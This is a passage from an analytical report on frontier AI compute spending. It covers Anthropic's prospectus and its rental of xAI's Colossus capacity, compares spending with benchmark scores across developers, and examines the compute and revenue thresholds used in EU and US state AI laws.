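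The two companies expanded the deal several times between May and October. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms "extending into 2029", according to its October prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times (2026). It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, and different fees until then.

The $120.5 billion is a ceiling. Tom's Hardware reports that neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027, but that either can cancel on 90 days' notice after that. If one side gave notice as soon as possible, the last payments would fall due between April and the end of June. Payments would then total at most $22 billion, less than a fifth of the ceiling, even at the full rate from December onwards.

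It is also hard to tell how much computing this money buys. The 220,000 chips of Colossus 1 provide about 160 million chip-hours a month, which would cost $480 million at $3.00 an hour, the top of Denain and Wu's range. The May contract cost more than twice that. Chips in Colossus 2 must account for some of the difference, but Anthropic probably also pays a high price. A year of payments at $3.1 billion a month would cover an owner's yearly costs for more than four gigawatts in Epoch AI's model, while the two Colossus sites together had somewhat over one gigawatt in May. A high price would also be consistent with Anthropic's prospectus, according to which computing bought at short notice usually costs more per unit. An analyst who converted the contract into chips at ordinary prices would overestimate what Anthropic gets from it.

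SpaceX's accounts support the view that Anthropic is paying. They attribute 34.5% of third-quarter revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter.

### Why owners and users need separate counts

SpaceX owned Colossus 1 in both April and June 2026, and satellite images from the two months would look much the same. In April, SpaceX could train and run Grok there, but in June the chips were used for Claude. Anyone who judged xAI and Anthropic by the hardware they owned would have missed this change and credited xAI with 220,000 chips that Anthropic was using.

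Present capability depends on who uses the chips and for what. Even a correct count of users doesn't show what the chips are used for. According to HotHardware, Anthropic said it would use the new capacity for paying subscribers, and it doubled the five-hour usage limits of its coding tool. So at least some of the chips went to inference, though they may have helped Anthropic's research indirectly by freeing other chips.

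Ownership is better evidence of a developer's means, because an owner can usually get its chips back. SpaceX could end the contracts in 2027 and have all of Colossus available for a new Grok a few months later. Anthropic could lose a large amount of compute because a competitor wanted it back, although it has longer contracts with other suppliers.

The same problem arises within Meta. The company owns most of the chips it uses, but outsiders can't see how many are used for Muse and how many for selecting advertisements. Meta could move chips from one use to the other without changing its capital expenditure.

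A chip count should be accompanied by the owner, the user, the purpose and the date. For Colossus 1, public documents cover all of these fairly well except the purpose, which they mostly omit.

### How long hardware takes to show in models

It may be unfair to judge either company by its results so far, since chips have to arrive before anyone can train on them. xAI's progress is also good evidence that hardware can help a late entrant catch up. The company was two years old when Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record score, compared with a gap of 5.9 points seven months earlier. It probably could not have done this without Colossus. Few companies could have come so close to the frontier so quickly by buying hardware, and Meta has now done something similar from a worse position.

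Three cases suggest that one to two years is a fair wait between the spending and the model, and longer when the money goes into land or a building that doesn't exist yet. Colossus had been running for about a year when Grok 4 came out. Zuckerberg announced Prometheus in July 2025, and Meta released the first models it is known to have trained there 15 months later. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's prospectus says that the company buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

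On that schedule, models released between 2026 and the end of 2027 are the proper test of the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, too early to reflect that spending, and even the 2024 spending had barely had time to help. The much larger purchases of 2026 may not show fully until 2028. Muse Wonder is an encouraging early result. If Meta is still behind at the end of 2027, after three years of record spending, the delay will no longer be a good explanation.

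If Meta does take the lead, that won't prove the hardware was responsible. Meta changed its researchers and training methods at about the same time as it opened Prometheus, and one company's history isn't enough to separate their effects. The hardware was probably necessary, but Llama 4 suggests that it wasn't sufficient.

The delay is a weaker excuse for xAI. It had the largest known training run in July 2025 and has since opened a second large site, but in August 2026 it was about six months behind the best model, twice as far behind as it had been with Grok 4. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Musk wrote on 10 November 2026 that Grok 4.8, which had finished pre-training, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months but offered no test results. His dates are somewhat doubtful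 because in 2025 he promised Grok 5 by the end of that year.

Late entrants are also chasing developers that may be speeding up. METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI help with the research accounted for most of the change. If that is right, a company with weaker models also gets less help building the next ones, and extra chips may not make up for it. METR's conclusions are far from certain, because they are based on one developer and on evidence that Anthropic mostly kept out of the published report.

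Grok 5 could meet Musk's prediction and still not be the best model, because Opus 5.5 is an old target. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day before Musk made his prediction. In late November, the newsletter thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 at its highest setting still led the Artificial Analysis index, even after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

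## Anthropic's prospectus: reading cloud bills and purchase commitments

Anthropic, which now rents much of xAI's hardware, published its prospectus in October 2026. A company must publish this document, which covers its accounts, main contracts and risks, before it sells shares to the American public. The prospectus gives a fairly exact figure for Anthropic's compute spending but much less information about what the chips did. Estimates of the company's future commitments ranged from $266 billion to $807 billion before Anthropic published a total of $895 billion.

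### What the filing adds to press estimates

Anthropic (2026) sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June. Journalists saw later drafts before Anthropic released the public version on 26 October. Anthropic blanked out the total of its commitments in that version (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026), then added the total and its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November.

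The accounts make it possible to check earlier estimates of Anthropic's compute spending. In 2025 Ed Zitron, the journalist who later published OpenAI's accounts, obtained figures for Anthropic's payments to Amazon's cloud business. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes his total of $2.66 billion for January to September 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher in the same months of 2026, which means the 2025 cost was about $4.4 billion. Zitron's figure is plausible, but it leaves out about 40% of the total because Anthropic also rents from Google and others.

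The financial-data firm PitchBook (2026) did worse, inferring from compute data that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after the cost of providing its service. Anthropic's entire compute bill for that quarter was $5.6 billion, against revenue of $11.6 billion, so 52% of the revenue would have been left even if every chip had been serving customers.

The prospectus is better evidence than a leak or an analyst's model because it covers all suppliers and Anthropic is legally liable for serious misstatements in it. But it is written for investors and reports compute in dollars. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how many gigawatts it uses or how its capacity is split between types of chip.

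Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $7.33 billion in 2025, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). They cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The bill for the third quarter alone was $9.9 billion.

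That last jump probably overstates how much more computing Anthropic got. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked in advance, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which it described as significantly more expensive. The quarterly bill rose by about 77%. If all $5 billion fell in the third quarter and cost twice the usual price, and the second quarter had no such purchases, computing rose by only about a third. Anthropic doesn't disclose the actual price difference. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.71, which is consistent with a higher price but could have other causes.

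### How journalists split the first-half bill

Anthropic's accounts don't include a line for training. Tom's Hardware estimated one by subtraction:

$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Disclosed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $8.95 billion | Disclosed |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | Disclosed as "cost of revenue"; that it is all compute is an assumption |
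| Free use of Claude | At most $640 million | Estimated |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Inferred, as the remainder |

The remainder is a minimum because both subtracted amounts are meant to be maximums. Cost of revenue may include expenses other than compute, such as customer support, in which case serving customers accounted for less than $2.38 billion of the compute bill and more was left for everything else. Tom's Hardware doesn't explain how it arrived at $640 million for free use. It may have started from sales and marketing costs, where companies can record the cost of free users.

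By this calculation, at least 66% of the compute bill went to training, research and internal use, up from at least 51% a year earlier. Revenue grew 14-fold over that year, while cost of revenue grew only 2.3-fold. This suggests that most of the extra money went into developing models, much as it did at OpenAI in 2024.

The $5.93 billion shouldn't be read as a training budget, because it includes Claude's work inside the company, which is inference and may be substantial. According to Financial Express, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Nobody outside Anthropic can subtract that work, so the $5.93 billion is a minimum for the whole category but not for research compute. The category also doesn't separate safety research from other research.

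The split also depends on an allocation method that Anthropic does not disclose. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If a group of chips serves customers by day and runs experiments at night, Anthropic could divide the cost by hours of use, or it could charge most of it to customers because it needs the chips to meet peak daytime demand. Both methods seem defensible, but they produce different research shares for the same work.

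Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic records the fees under sales and marketing. If the fees cover any of the computing behind those sales, the reported cost of serving Claude is too low, and the compute total may be too.

Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so the low serving share doesn't reflect weak demand. The company was leaving some demand unmet while most of its spending went elsewhere. The accounts fit two explanations: Anthropic may have reserved compute for research instead of serving more customers, or serving Claude may cost it very little.

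### Why the totals for future commitments differ

Anyone who read the news about Anthropic's commitments that autumn could have come across all of these totals.

| Total | Date or version | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $266 billion | End of June 2026 | Minimum purchase commitments, without equipment leases |
| $417 billion | Signed since the end of 2025 | Compute and infrastructure agreements lasting one to 20 years |
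| $518 billion | September draft | Deals with six suppliers |
| $542–567 billion | October filing | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of planned TPU capacity |
| $782–807 billion | October filing | Nine deals, at their minimum, maximum or estimated values |
| $895 billion | November amendment | Anthropic's total of purchase commitments and leases |

The $518 billion figure comes from a Reuters story that CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The contracts in the story add up to about that amount: $161.2 billion of equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts are minimums, the xAI amount is the most that Anthropic might pay under a largely cancellable contract,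 and the AMD amount is an expected value. Without xAI and AMD, the total is $413.7 billion, which matches Reuters' statement that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Tom's Hardware added up nine deals in the public filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion, up to $289 billion more than the September total. About $53 billion of the difference came from larger contracts with Microsoft, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Another $86 billion came from including two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. The remaining $125 billion to $150 billion is for TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, with payments that depend on how much the providers make available. Anthropic's obligations grew between the two versions, but most of the increase came from counting items that the September total left out.

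News reports can also misdate commitments. The $417 billion covers agreements signed since the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Hindustan Times. But UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), summarising Fortune, describes it as already agreed by 31 December 2025. That can't be right, because Anthropic had only $55 billion of purchase commitments on that date and about $50 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

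Anthropic's own total is $895.4 billion, which is higher than the press totals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that this figure excludes the planned TPU capacity and the AMD deal, neither of which has a fixed dollar commitment. Purchase commitments make up about $314 billion, which would leave about $581 billion for leases. The seven largest named contracts add up to roughly $644 billion, so some $250 billion must come from deals that received less attention.

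About $213.8 billion of this total isn't firm, because it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, finished buildings and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Subtracting that amount leaves about $682 billion. Adding the excluded TPU and AMD deals to the full total gives more than $1 trillion. A writer could honestly use either figure, as long as they tell the reader which one it is.

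The payment dates matter more than the $895.4 billion total for judging what Anthropic can do soon. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, while a year of compute at the third quarter's rate costs just under $40 billion, so the $69.8 billion is a useful sign of how fast its capacity may grow next year. Payments through the end of 2030 come to $447.5 billion. The other half of the total is spread over 2031 to 2045, and nobody can say much about the price of computing or the models Anthropic will train that far ahead.

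### What Anthropic owes Amazon, Nscale and Lambda

Anthropic's contract with Amazon sets a minimum of $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. If Anthropic uses less, it pays the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. If it used $70 billion of capacity, it would still owe the remaining $40 billion, and if it used $150 billion, it would pay the full $150 billion. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. The contract is therefore strong evidence of what Anthropic will pay Amazon, but weaker evidence of how much computing Anthropic will do.

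The Nscale contract instead sets a maximum of $44.6 billion. Nscale may bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so if half the capacity never arrives, Anthropic owes roughly half the money. The deal covers six years and about 460 megawatts in West Virginia, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*.

The Nscale contract is one of the few with figures for both price and power. Its price is about $16 billion a year per gigawatt, nearly twice the $8.5 billion that an owner would pay in Epoch AI's model of a typical data centre. Newer chips and Nscale's profit may explain the difference. Using the owner's cost to estimate the contract's capacity would give an overestimate of almost 900 megawatts in total.

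Lambda's contract is worth about $41.3 billion, but either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on the building in time. The other $6.4 billion doesn't depend on the lease. The three contracts total almost $196 billion, but that figure combines a minimum, a maximum and a mostly conditional amount, so it isn't a forecast of what Anthropic will pay.

### From signing to use

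Anthropic made its deal with Nscale in August 2026, and the capacity should come online more than a year later, in late 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*. Microsoft's contract has a similar delay. Anthropic announced a $30 billion commitment in November 2025, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported, but the minimum payments run from November 2026 to May 2033. The minimum had grown to $44.9 billion by the October filing. SpaceX, by contrast, could hand over capacity within weeks because its data centre was already running.

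Anthropic records most of these costs only "as compute becomes available to us", so its quarterly compute expense is a reasonable guide to its current capacity, apart from changes in price. Anthropic's signed leases that hadn't begun rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026, without adding any capacity it could use yet.

After delivery, Anthropic still has to decide whether to use the chips for customers or research, so chips ordered for one purpose can end up serving the other. The company may also have bought too much. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said early in 2026 that if he planned for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold, the company would go bankrupt. A large commitment shows how much demand Anthropic expects, but if that demand doesn't come, it will take money away from all research, including safety research.

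### Confirming a deal without counting it twice

Suppliers must file their own reports, which sometimes contain what a developer hasn't disclosed. The monthly price of the SpaceX contract appeared in SpaceX's prospectus five months before Anthropic published its own, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* used it in June to infer what the sealed draft might contain. Cape Fear Advisors traced other deals the same way in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Power figures and delivery dates are more useful than dollar amounts for estimating future capacity, and a July filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf gives both for a 20-year lease in Kentucky of about 401 megawatts, with delivery in 2027 and 2028.

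Cape Fear Advisors found a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in the company's press release but in none of its regulatory filings. Not finding a deal in a supplier's filings is therefore poor evidence that no deal exists, particularly when the supplier is so large that one contract wouldn't be noticeable in its totals.

Suppliers may also leave out the customer's name, which is a problem when several companies stand between a developer and its chips. Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal* describes a Texas data centre that Hut 8 is building for about $20 billion. In July, Hut 8 announced that the whole site had been leased but didn't name the tenant, which was Nvidia. Lambda will put Nvidia chips there and sell the computing to Anthropic for about $35 billion. A list of AI spending could include Hut 8's construction budget, Nvidia's lease,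 Lambda's chip purchases and Anthropic's contract, although Anthropic will get only one data centre's worth of computing and its payments should ultimately cover much of the other three expenses.

Broadcom's leasing deals carry the same risk. One announced on 26 October works like the $34.5 billion TPU deal and is funded with $63 billion from banks and the investment firm Blackstone. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any gap between what the equipment sells for and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion. Adding that guarantee to the lease payments would be a mistake, because it concerns the same equipment and Broadcom may never have to pay it.

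UA.News gives $125.2 billion as the lease payments for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which Anthropic leases capacity more directly instead of buying cloud services. This amount appears to be part of the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, so adding the two would probably count it twice. The difference between them is $36 billion, the same amount that Augment gives for an earlier chip-leasing deal. Only the text of the leases could settle whether the two totals overlap.

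Many of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors. A private sale raised $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturers Micron and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). This was separate from the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares at $83 on 18 November, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Much of the $26 billion may return to the same companies as payment for chips and computing. Counting both the investment and the later purchases as separate funds for AI would count some of the money twice.

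By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, a fact that the newsletter thezvi found the most striking in the filing. The share sale increased its holdings to roughly $239 billion, more than three times what it owes over the first 12 months but only about a quarter of its total commitments. Anthropic can't simply spend some of its other funding on researchers' pay or safety work. Amazon will release up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity, and Broadcom may lend up to $42 billion towards lease payments.

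### Spending and capability at five developers

Anthropic's spending figure for 2025 can now be compared with the nearest equivalents for the other developers. The capability scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026. Spending in 2025 is a reasonable match for these scores because spending usually takes a year or more to affect models' capabilities.

| Developer | Annual spending | What the spending figure covers | Best model listed | Index score |
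|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $72.2 billion | All capital expenditure in 2025 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155 |
| OpenAI | $17.2 billion | All services bought from Microsoft in 2025 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |
| xAI | About $8.5 billion | Modelled yearly cost of owning and running one gigawatt, roughly its capacity in May 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 156 |
| Anthropic | $7.3 billion | Compute and infrastructure expense in 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 |
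| DeepSeek | About $0.6 billion | SemiAnalysis's hardware and operating estimate of January 2025, spread over four years | V4-Pro | No score; three to six months behind by its own estimate |

The rankings by money and by score don't match. Meta is first by money but last among the four developers with scores, and Anthropic is fourth by money but second by score. Only xAI and probably DeepSeek hold the same place in both. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, when a Meta model five months behind the record scored about 153. A lag of three to six months would put V4-Pro near that level.

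But the spending figures measure such different things that their order isn't reliable either. Meta's figure includes buildings and the servers used to choose advertisements, and it counts the full price of equipment at purchase, whereas Anthropic's mostly counts a year's use. If a quarter of Meta's purchases were for large models and the equipment lasted five years, that share would cost less than $4 billion a year, below Anthropic's bill. Purchases from earlier years and the capacity Meta rents would add to that.

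OpenAI's figure comes from leaked accounts. It leaves out other cloud suppliers and may include services other than compute. xAI's figure is an estimate based on the size of its data centres rather than a record of spending, and it covers chips that Anthropic now rents. DeepSeek's figure is based on SemiAnalysis's shaky estimate for hardware that a hedge fund also uses, and it assumes a four-year spread.

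The scores have smaller problems. The OpenAI and Anthropic scores come from a slightly later edition than the Meta and xAI scores because Astra came out after the 1 September cut-off. Epoch AI adjusts old scores when it adds new results. These adjustments are unlikely to close the eight-point gap between Anthropic and xAI, but they could easily reverse the order of xAI and Meta. The cut-off date also matters because Meta released Muse Wonder Full a month later, and it beat both Astra and Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index.

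OpenAI and Anthropic make the fairest comparison, since both figures are mainly payments for computing in the same calendar year. OpenAI spent about 2.3 times as much and scored two points higher, a gap too small to mean much. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has since overtaken Astra. Based on the slope in the MIT study, 2.3 times the training compute would raise a score from 50% to only about 57%, and ordinary differences in efficiency between models are larger than that.

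## Laws that use compute, cost or revenue as a trigger

A law needs a definite test for who must comply, whereas an investor can weigh a compute figure alongside other evidence. The European Union and three American states have each chosen thresholds that developers can calculate for themselves. Training-compute thresholds are meant to identify models that may be dangerous, and revenue thresholds are meant to identify companies that can afford testers and auditors. Training-cost thresholds do some of both, but lawmakers have mostly abandoned them.

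### The tests in the legal texts

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the provider can contest | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent on compute for such models | Replaced in March 2026 |
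| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027, with main duties a year later |

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to. The law firm Pinsent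 Masons explains that providers should know in advance that a model will meet it, because large training runs take a lot of planning.

A provider can rebut the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk only with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025), so low revenue is no defence. Rebuttal should be easiest for an ageing model, because the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes models with systemic risk as those that are currently the most advanced or have an equivalent impact. Meta's published figures put Llama 3.1-405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it scores 129 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, so Meta could reasonably argue that the model no longer belongs in this class.

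California's SB 1047 combined a compute test with a cost test. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), valued the compute at average cloud prices when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, defended the dollar amounts by saying they would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The cost test was therefore mainly a measure of the company's means. The bill capped its largest fines at 10% of the price of the compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would have faced a smaller maximum fine.

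SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto. It kept the compute threshold but dropped the one based on training cost. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the compute figure matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Any developer of a model above that threshold must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only developers whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million the year before must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a yearly review to keep this group limited to "well-resourced" developers, so the revenue test is almost certainly meant to measure a developer's resources.

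New York's RAISE Act was at first closer to SB 1047 but later adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois added a yearly independent audit for large companies, according to the same firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

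Revenue is easy to check but a poor measure of a young company's resources. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars and sells nothing avoids the heavier duties, whatever models it trains. The first version of New York's law would have covered it once it had spent $100 million on training frontier models.

None of these tests measures safety effort, but the state laws produce some evidence of it because they require large developers to summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

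### What counts towards the total

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU total covers computing that contributes directly to changes in the model's parameters, including synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Separate experiments are presumably excluded. The state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but don't mention synthetic data or experiments. All these laws therefore leave out most of a developer's spending on research compute, since final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's in 2024.

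These rules can decide whether a model is covered. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold. Post-training, which included training several specialist models, very probably pushed the total above it.

The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) offer two ways to estimate compute, a hardware-based method that uses chip-hours and an architecture-based method that uses parameters and tokens. The architecture-based estimate can be badly wrong for a mixture-of-experts model. For example, the MIT study's overcount for DeepSeek-V3 would put the model well above the EU threshold, although its actual compute was well below it.

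These laws mostly don't apply to companies that modify somebody else's model. Under EU rules, such companies become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That threshold is high enough that an outside company could have turned V3 into a rival to OpenAI's o1 without becoming a provider, since the reinforcement learning behind R1 took less than a fifth as many chip-hours as V3's training. In New York, companies that only build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

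Distillation is even harder to capture by counting operations. Generating the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used in R1's last stages would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP with a model of V3's size, at two operations per active parameter per token. Adding that barely changes the total, and nobody adds the compute that trained the teacher model.

The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own final training run cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's V3 run would have cost just over that amount at $2 per chip-hour and less than it at $1.50. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a company that had made only one cheap distilled model would have been exempt at either price. The clause applied mainly to large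 developers' own smaller models. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause.

### How the limits drift

Chips get cheaper for the same performance, so a fixed dollar limit allows more computing each year. At the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, $100 million buys five times as many operations after five years. A 10²⁶ FLOP run costs between $120 million and $560 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions. If cloud prices fell at the same rate, that cost would drop below $100 million after seven months at the low end and a little over five years at the high end. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts with inflation, so the computing it allowed would have grown slightly faster.

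Cloud prices can also rise. In 2026, Anthropic paid well above its usual price for capacity at short notice. When a shortage raises prices like this, a cost test can become stricter without any change in the model.

As training methods improve, a model trained with a fixed amount of compute becomes more capable, so a fixed FLOP threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. If efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ in two years. The largest training runs also keep growing, and Grok 4's was already about 50 times the EU threshold.

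A compute threshold meant to cover frontier models has to rise as the largest models grow, while one meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger has to fall as less compute is needed to reach that level. SB 1047 directed a state agency to update its threshold to fit models posing a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53 calls for definitions that fit the frontier. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", but lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons, which could justify either raising or lowering it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

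### A strong model below the line and a costly one above it

DeepSeek-V3 rivalled leading models of its time, but its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the American one. The EU presumption therefore excludes DeepSeek-V3 but covers Llama 3.1-405B, which used more than ten times as much compute and scores about four points lower on Epoch AI's index.

V3 still counts as a general-purpose model under the AI Act, because its training compute is far above the 10²³ FLOP at which the European Commission applies that label to models that can generate language. The Commission could also designate it as a systemic risk, but somebody would have to notice the model first. V3's good benchmark scores show that the AI Act's compute-based presumption of systemic risk is a poor guide to which models are most capable, but they don't establish that V3 was dangerous.

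GPT-4.5 is an example of the opposite error. Its training run probably cost about $390 million and seems to have used enough compute to reach both the EU and the state limits. OpenAI reported in the model's February 2025 system card, a safety report published with the release, that it had found no significant increase in risk over existing models. It rated GPT-4.5 low for the ability to act autonomously, though a month earlier it had rated o3-mini, a smaller and far cheaper reasoning model, medium. These are OpenAI's own judgements, but they are consistent with GPT-4.5's disappointing reception.

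### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but argue that it is practical to use. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it doesn't depend on what the model will be used for. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies. Capability tests are better evidence of danger, but they can't be run until a model exists, and running them on every model would waste a lot of effort. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and testing those models to decide what precautions they need.

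In rough terms, SB 53 requires large developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to set their own capability thresholds and assess their models against them. A false alarm such as GPT-4.5 therefore leads to some testing and paperwork, which cost little compared with a $390 million training run.

Capable models that fall below a compute limit are the harder problem, because nobody has to test them. By the MIT study's equation, a model with a third of another's compute should outscore it about 30% of the time, but a model with a hundredth of the compute should do so less than 2% of the time. A compute limit is therefore fairly reliable for excluding models far below it, but not for sorting models close to it.

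Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Her main reason is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, distillation and extra compute when the model is used all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. She also doubts that anyone can predict which dangerous abilities will appear at a given scale. If governments do use compute thresholds, she would prefer that they adjust as the field changes and form part of a broader index of risk.

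Much of what has happened since supports her objection. For instance, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 without a larger training run. But her objection is strongest against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler need only the weaker claim that the models most worth testing usually take a lot of compute. That still seems true of frontier models, but it becomes less true of models with any particular dangerous ability as that ability gets cheaper to reproduce.

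Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

The point about small models is right, but it is an odd reason to veto a bill covering large ones. It supports adding a second test for specialised models, such as those trained on biological data. On high-risk settings, thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build unsafe systems, nobody can enforce restrictions on what users do with them. That reply is most convincing for open-weight models, which the developer can't withdraw after release.

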